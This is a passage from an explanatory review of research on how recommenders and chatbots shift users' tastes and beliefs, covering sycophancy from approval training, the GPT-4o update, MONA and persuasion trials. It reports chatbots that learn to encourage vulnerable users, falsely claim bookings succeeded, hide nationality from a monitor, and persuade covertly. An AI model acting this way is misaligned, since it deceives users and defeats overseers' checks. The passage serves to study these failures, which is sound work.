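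The top result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24%, a loss of about 44% of its traffic. Moving it down two places reduced its traffic by more than half. On pages with shopping boxes, demotion, boxes and advertisements together reduced its traffic by 66%, though only 3.2% of the recorded clicks came from such pages.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, with 70% of those coming when the site ranks in the top two results. Using a slightly smaller effect for second place, they estimate that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

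In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. So when a search engine puts a page first because it predicts people will click it, the placement tends to make the prediction come true, even if another page would have served them better. Relevance still mattered, since Google's usual top result did better in first place than other results did there.

The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for the public, and the roughly 600 searches on Bing were too few to support much of a conclusion. The Commission did report a similar effect in the UK for a drop of two places. The design also assumes that the arrangement of one search does not affect how people behave in the next, which is a more important limit for the question of taste. It therefore measures power over clicks at the moment of choice and leaves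 out any lasting change in what people want.

### Estimating a change in taste before it happens

Lasting changes in taste are harder to measure because a platform can observe people's choices but not their preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating these changes before a new recommender is released to the public.

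Their method assumes that the more engaging a person would find an item, the more likely they are to pick it. Developers train a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences from their history, and training improves those estimates until, combined with this assumption, they predict the user's next choice well.

The developers can then try a new recommender on simulated users. The recommender offers some items, the network and the rule produce a choice, and that choice is added to the user's history. Repeating this gives the network's prediction of how preferences will change over time.

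The next problem is deciding which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues compare the user's new tastes with two reference points, the tastes the user started with and those the user would have developed if the system had shown items at random. They do not try to define a good change. If a recommender has turned a jazz fan into a fan of celebrity gossip, the gossip scores well on present engagement but badly against the user's original tastes. A penalised recommender has to do well on present engagement and against both reference points, and the experiments weighted these three measures equally.

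They tested the method on simulated users who became more predictable, and so more profitable, if their tastes moved in certain directions. Some recommenders pursued immediate engagement and others pursued engagement over the long term. Each score is an average over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Recommender | Engagement with present tastes | Score by starting tastes | Score by tastes under random items | Total |
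|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty was the most engaging. It drew users' tastes towards a single point, and the items they ended up choosing had almost no value when judged by their original tastes. The short-term recommender moved tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so a system can change people considerably even when it has no incentive to change them for later gain.

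The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree. The penalised systems' high totals are also less impressive than they look, because the systems were trained to raise that total.

Those figures come from training and scoring on the simulated users' true preferences, which no real developer would have. When the researchers used the network's estimates instead, the penalised long-term recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the network estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. A developer relying on these estimates would have chosen the better recommender but badly underestimated how much the other one changed people.

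Real preferences would be harder to estimate because they also depend on what people believe about the world, and the assumed rule for how people choose might be wrong. The reference points are also debatable, since a random feed only roughly approximates having no recommender, and strictly preserving someone's starting tastes would penalise changes they would welcome.

### What experiments on real users have found

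Field experiments can't observe preferences directly either, so they measure opinions and behaviour. Several have found little change in opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on users' attitudes. But according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, which is very short compared with years of daily use.

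A large study during the 2020 US election replaced Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and also found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests why switching an algorithm off might be a poor way to measure the effect it had while it was on.

In the summer of 2023, researchers randomly assigned US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

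Switching on X's feed algorithm moved users' opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side. One of the researchers told PsyPost that the effects on opinion were small by the usual conventions but had appeared in only seven weeks (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026).

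The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and people who had switched it on became more likely to follow such accounts. Those accounts would stay in their feeds even if they later switched it off. Gauthier and colleagues checked these users' chronological feeds after the experiment and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched. If the algorithm had already influenced which accounts many Facebook and Instagram users followed, turning it off in 2020 would have come too late to show its effect.

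Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed, and so had rejected X's default, may respond differently to an algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the difference between the two groups, but the researchers could not rule out the influence of unrecorded characteristics such as personality.

The experiment also doesn't show that X selected posts in order to change political opinions. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the change in opinion may have been a by-product of promoting popular posts.

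A lasting change in behaviour does not necessarily mean that people's tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did while it ran, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and users' feeds and engagement remained different afterwards. The evidence suggested that changes in the recommender, and not just persuasion or novelty, explained the lasting effect. Some users may have been interested in the material all along, and the campaign may simply have given the recommender data on that interest.

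The X experiment is better evidence that people themselves changed, because it measured their opinions directly through surveys. But when they answered, they were still getting new posts from the accounts they had started following, so it is unclear how long their opinions would last without those posts.

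## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A recommender chooses from posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply for each user. Its developer may train it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the people who read the replies also help to grade them.

This training is called *reinforcement learning*. In outline, the chatbot writes replies to many prompts, each reply receives a score called a *reward*, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward can come directly from ratings or from a *preference model*, a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer. *Who's in Charge?* notes that developers now also train on examples generated from written principles, but that human feedback is still central.

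### How a user's state of mind enters the reward

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to put his savings into a restaurant, and the figures he gives look bad. One possible reply points out that the rent would eat the profits. Another praises his courage. He reads whichever reply he gets, feels better or worse about himself and his plan, and clicks:

reply → user's beliefs and mood → rating → reward

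The share adviser's forecast could affect its score only through the manager's trades and the market. A chatbot trained on its users' approval can affect its score more directly, because the score depends almost entirely on what the user thinks of the reply. A reply can earn a thumbs-up by being right, by flattering the user, or by telling him something false that he can't check, and the recorded click is the same in each case. Training can therefore produce flattery even if nobody at the company wants it. This is usually called *sycophancy*, which Anthropic describes as telling people what they want to hear.

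Users differ, and a chatbot can often tell from the conversation what kind of user it has. Suppose that 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 20% of the time. The other 2% approve of honest advice 30% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. The average approval is then:

| How the chatbot behaves | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.790 |
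| Encouraging with everyone | 0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.214 |
| Honest with the 98%, encouraging with the 2% | 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.802 |

The chatbot that treats the two groups differently scores highest, but it beats the honest one by only 1.2 percentage points, which few people watching the average would notice. If the vulnerable group were smaller, the gain would shrink but never become a loss, as long as the chatbot could recognise the group's members.

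### Learning to single out the vulnerable

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would produce such behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and placed it in four kinds of conversation. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

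| Conversation | Why a user might reward bad behaviour | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes being supported | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
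| Advice about trying something risky | A user who goes ahead enjoys it and rates later replies higher | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user holds a strong opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

In each round of training, the researchers collected conversations and marked those with especially good or bad ratings. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels rather than from comparisons of two replies to the same prompt. The updated model held the next round of conversations. At the start, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

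Not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward it for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also varied the share of users who did. Even when only 2% did, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. The same model responded differently to two almost identical user descriptions, one of a gullible person and one of an independent person. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

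The researchers then tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but made the chatbot look better on safety tests. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to nudge people out of booking, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to catch. In other tasks, GPT-4o-mini removed a large fraction of the conversations, and the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

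Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change. The therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original. A test without vulnerable users doesn't trigger the bad behavior.

No real people took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice task has an unrealistic premise, but argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward bad behaviour. That seems plausible, but the simulated minority was also unusually uniform. Real vulnerable users would approve of different things for different reasons, so the chatbot would have a weaker pattern to learn from. Paid raters are probably harder to exploit than users, because the chatbot usually has no information about who will rate it and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

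### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. It says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account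 reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the new reward.

OpenAI had tested the model before release. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users appeared to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model.

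The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because the model had been trained to win users' approval, and the test measured that approval with signals such as thumbs-up clicks and users' choices between replies. The testers were more useful because they compared the replies with a description of how the model should behave.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, and this took about 24 hours. It also said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release tests and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

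Another planned fix was to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This would penalise flattery that people later resent, but it could also reward a chatbot for making people dependent on it, as in Oberman's model of reliance. Carroll and colleagues had raised the same concern about recommender systems in 2023. Some platforms were considering long-term metrics, partly to discourage clickbait, but these could reward slower, less visible manipulation.

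### Ratings in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Automated classifiers checked for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. The researchers call this *disempowerment potential*. They say "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or goes on to do. On a four-level severity scale, more than 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's.

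Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health. In software development, which accounted for around 40% of use, they made up less than 1%.

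In these conversations, the model endorsed what the user already believed, for example that relatives and government agencies were secretly watching them, and the user returned with an expanded version of the same belief. The model rarely invented facts. In other conversations, it wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or family members.

The classifiers also flagged signs of actual harm, with users adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acting against their values in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to the same conversation to say so.

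In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Where there were signs of actual harm, ratings were still above average if users had come to believe something false, but well below average if they had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. The low ratings are probably because many of these conversations included expressions of regret. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but users who don't realise they have been misled will tend to give good ratings.

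This doesn't establish that Claude's training rewards disempowerment. Users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers tested the training signal more directly with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 replies to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one a preference model scored highest. If the preference model had favoured disempowering replies, choosing from more replies should have made the top-scoring one disempowering more often. The rate hardly changed. The preference model was less biased than the raw ratings, but it didn't steer away from disempowering replies either.

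*AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,405 people, which Stanford University researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make up, yet they trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. In one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. The researchers also found that 11 models endorsed users' behaviour 49 percentage points more often than people, who endorsed it 39% of the time.

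### Sycophancy in newer models

It is hard to tell how much this has improved. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes another Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that got worse. In November 2026, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* reported on a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly gave up established facts about climate change when users objected.

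By contrast, Anthropic found in its tests that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising became slightly more common, so some of the improvement may have come from making the model less agreeable in general. The model was also much more likely than earlier ones to mention that it might be in a test. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this on the model's behaviour, but good test results are still somewhat weaker evidence of how it treats real users.

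These findings may all be correct, since giving way on a scientific fact, praising a bad decision and endorsing a delusion are different failures. A developer can reduce one without affecting the others.

### Whether this is manipulation

Carroll and colleagues' four criteria, incentive, intent, covertness and harm, give a different result for each of these cases.

The incentive is clearest in the simulations, where Williams and colleagues built it into the users' ratings. OpenAI unintentionally created such an incentive when it began rewarding thumbs-up clicks. The evidence for Claude is mixed, because users' ratings favoured the risky conversations but the preference model's scores did not.

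Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The therapy chatbot had alternatives, since it gave most users good advice, and it benefited from encouraging the vulnerable ones because that raised its reward. Whether it foresaw the results is less certain. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before replying, it sometimes described manipulating the user, nearly always with the justification that this was for the user's own good. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. OpenAI's accounts contain no sign of planning, and a model that flatters everyone may only be repeating a learned habit.

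*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The false booking report is clearly covert, because the user can't see the error message. Flattery is less clear, because a user can see that a chatbot agrees with them, but not that agreement scored well in training. Carroll and colleagues count influence as persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it. Many of the Claude users had asked for a verdict on their behaviour or their partner's, but asking for a verdict doesn't mean agreeing to a flattering one.

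One proposed test for harm is whether the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted. The simulated users could not be harmed, and OpenAI described risks to mental health without documenting individual cases. Some Claude users lost money or damaged relationships after acting on beliefs that Claude had endorsed, though some might have done the same without it.

The booking chatbot comes closest to manipulation, though the main doubt is whether it intended to manipulate anyone. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, the GPT-4o update looks like steering as defined here, because training had favoured its replies for their effect on users' ratings. The Claude study has the best evidence of harm to real people but the weakest evidence of an incentive. Developers can act without settling the question of intent, because they control the incentive.

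### MONA: approval before the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change the incentive by changing which rewards count towards each step. The name stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows, so when a system takes step 1 it learns to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for that step, r₂ the reward for the next, and γ a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Under MONA it learns to maximise

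r₁ + A₁

where A₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer gives this judgement without seeing what the step leads to, and no later reward is passed back. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer can recognise as sensible.

In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial test cases that a bad program could pass. MONA used the same rewards, but did not pass the reward for the program back to the step of writing test cases. The resulting model received less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

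In another task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found nothing. The MONA model did about as well as possible without that information, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions.

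Farquhar and colleagues also used a causal influence diagram to prove more generally that an ordinary system has a control incentive over every later state and reward, whereas a MONA system has none beyond the current step. A chatbot trained with MONA would have no incentive to make a user dependent today to get better ratings next month. This protection covers only training. If the company then used A/B tests to choose among MONA-trained versions, long-term effects on users could again influence which one it chose, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments with an outer loop.

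MONA does not prevent sycophancy within a single reply, as Farquhar and colleagues state. Williams and colleagues' therapy conversations consisted of one reply and one rating, so there was no later reward for MONA to cut off. In principle, a developer could have someone other than the user rate the replies, so that the reward depended on the rater's judgement instead of the user's mood. The proof still allows the system a control incentive over the approval it receives, which it can raise by making a poor step look promising. Letting the system explain its reasons helps the overseer understand an unfamiliar plan, but also gives the system another opportunity to mislead.

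MONA also limits performance. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down, so a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct. Longer steps allow more ambitious behaviour, but they also leave more room for harmful behaviour that the overseer misses.

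A developer might hope to improve the overseer's judgement by showing it how each step turned out. The researchers tried a version of this in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of a model complete the decision and used the result as approval, and the hidden signals about nationality returned. They also discuss a proposal to reduce sycophancy by showing raters the simulated consequences of the advice, but they prefer to keep outcomes out of the reward and deal with sycophancy in other ways.

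That choice gives up some useful information. Claude users who regretted sending a message gave low ratings, and an overseer approving the message in advance could not have known they would regret it. But users who had adopted false beliefs gave high ratings even afterwards, so waiting for the outcome would have corrected those cases only if someone other than the users had judged it.

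## Controlled trials of how far AI outputs move people

In controlled trials, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an AI system, or to no persuasive AI at all, and compare what the groups later think and do. This lets them estimate what people would have done without the AI. Simulated users can show what training might teach a chatbot, and logs of real conversations can show how people use one, but neither provides this comparison.

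### What a trial needs

A bank can test whether its chatbot pushes savers towards the bank's own investment fund by randomly assigning some savers to use the chatbot and others not to. The groups should then differ on average only in the advice they get, so the effect is the average outcome in the first group minus the average in the second. Comparing savers who chose to use the chatbot with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who ask about funds are probably keener to buy one already.

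The comparison group determines what that difference measures. If the comparison group gets no advice, the difference measures the chatbot's total influence, including the effect of any useful facts. If the group uses the same chatbot without the instruction to favour the bank's fund, the difference measures the effect of the instruction, which is closer to steering. The bank could also give the group a one-sided leaflet, to measure how much conversation adds to one-sided information. Trials use different comparison groups, so their results can't simply be ranked by size.

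The bank should also choose the target outcome before it collects any data. If it tests twenty outcomes at the usual 5% level and the chatbot has no effect, it should expect one false positive on average. It needs to record what savers do with their money as well as what they say, since someone may praise a fund and never buy it. It should also measure the effect again later. An effect that fades within a week matters if the saver buys on the first day, but much less if the decision is a year away.

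### Learning to exploit a model of human choice

An early experiment of this kind used no language. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network on records of people's choices until it could predict their next one. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to push this simulated person towards a chosen behaviour, because training it directly on people would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the adversary on new human players.

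In the first task, players repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes won a cent. The adversary decided in advance which square would pay in each round. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply give one square more rewards. Players still chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time. Simulations suggest that the adversary placed the target's rewards in rounds when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that one.

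The adversary did better against the neural network that imitated humans than against people. The network chose the target 76.4% of the time, so a simulation can overstate an effect on people. The adversary's success also depended on training against a good model of people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the network to choose the target only 58.1% of the time.

The second task asked people to press a key when they saw a common shape but not when they saw a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 rounds by changing only the order of the shapes. In the third task, a player could invest money with the adversary, which received three times the amount and chose how much to return. One version, trained to maximise its own earnings, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round.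 Another, trained to equalise earnings, narrowed the gap between its earnings and the player's.

These were small games with tiny stakes. The 50% baseline for the first task was an assumption about how people would choose between equally rewarding squares, not a measurement from a control group. The adversary also controlled the consequences of each choice, which an adviser usually can't. But the experiment showed that a system can learn from records of people's ordinary behaviour how to steer them.

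### Hidden aims in conversation

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) tested AI advice by giving 233 people hypothetical problems about money or emotions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four, talked to an AI agent based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

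A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a secret target among the harmful options. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points for steering the user to that target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

The results are *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. In the financial problems, the odds that someone would rate the hidden target above the good option were 5.24 times as high with the manipulative agent as with the neutral one. In the emotional problems, they were 5.52 times as high. If 20% of people did so with the neutral agent, an odds ratio of 5.24 would mean that about 57% did so with the manipulative one.

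The agent with the list of tactics had odds ratios of 7.96 and 5.71, but Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the list made it more effective overall. Giving the model a hidden aim was enough to sway participants without the list. The study's main weakness is that participants rated options for an imaginary user and lost nothing by changing their minds.

Google DeepMind added small financial stakes to its own evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants gave their opinions and could also give up part of a bonus to support a campaign, back an investment strategy or try a supplement. They learned only afterwards that the organisations and products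 were fictitious.

The comparison group read cards that favoured one side, so the trial measured the AI's effect beyond that of slanted information. One version of the AI was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had a hidden goal but no instruction to use those tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone.

| Topic | Where the groups differed significantly |
|---|---|
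| Public policy | Both versions of the AI changed opinions and willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, but not donations |
| Investment | Both versions changed opinions and the willingness to stake a bonus more than the cards did |
| Health | The version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences, but neither version affected spending on supplements |

In the health experiments, the version without manipulative instructions was even less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already held. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer that tests a model only on British voters learns little about how it affects Indian patients.

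On public policy, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other version, but the two did not differ significantly in how far they moved people. Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of manipulative phrases in a transcript did not consistently predict success, although counting them is much cheaper than running a trial.

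### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

Comparing AI with skilled human persuaders helps show whether AI persuasion is unusually strong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their planned analyses before collecting data. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

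The researchers tried to give the human side a good chance. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved people by about 13 points on average and outperformed every group:

| Human persuaders | Their average effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
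| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they used more facts, but their small improvement could have been due to chance.

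Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies was far more effective. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. Across the groups tested, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

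The AI's advantage therefore probably came from giving more information, though the researchers did not vary the number of claims independently of length and speed. The claims did not need to be true to persuade, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Whether people felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate.

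In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered the policy questions, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers offered its participants another £1 bonus and found no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

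### Changing minds and getting people to act

An AI that is better at changing opinions is not necessarily better at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions with their own name and email address. A conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

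The researchers then compared different combinations of models and instructions. In both experiments, there was almost no correlation between how much a combination changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. In the second experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points when the AI could use all the methods together.

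One explanation is that the two effects happened to different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A trial that measured only opinions would not detect that more supporters signed.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the effect on signing, because the second experiment compared only eight methods and their effects on signing were fairly similar. That left little variation for opinions to predict.

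### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these trials, researchers paid people to discuss the topic on which the AI was meant to change their views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built a chatbot platform with web search and voice features, and had registered voters in three US states use it for a month to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

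For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. Its instructions were to add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, when they fit naturally into a discussion of something like jobs or taxes. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their position.

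The covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects correspond to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it is compatible with no effect or with one large enough to decide a close election.

Part of the difference is that many people never saw the covert argument. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% of the group never saw a mention, and basic income came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

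Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those the argument did reach. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard it argue its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

This calculation assumes that the hidden instruction affected opinions only through those arguments. If so, lack of exposure explains a factor of about two of the difference, and the open conversation was still about five times as effective as the covert remarks were among people who saw them.

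The models could move people further than they did on the platform. In a separate test, both models used there moved opinions on basic income by more than half a standard deviation in a single open conversation. The sentences naming the policy came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation on the platform, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

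Timing probably also mattered. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old when they measured its effect. They cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks later, because the covert effect was so small, so the trial didn't measure how much of the 21 points lasted. The decline Hackenburg and colleagues found in their debater experiments suggests much of it would have faded.

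The two 2026 results are therefore compatible. AI can be very persuasive in a sustained conversation about the topic, but much less so through occasional remarks in conversations about other things.

Hidden aims may be harmful even if they stay hidden. During the first month, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that, for some of them, secretly favoured it. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. People who ask an AI for advice also bring up the subject themselves and want a full answer, so their situation is closer to this experiment, or to Sabour and colleagues', than to one where a chatbot mentions basic income only when the chance arises.

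Users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, although they used it about as much as other participants used theirs. They knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

### Moving a decision and improving it

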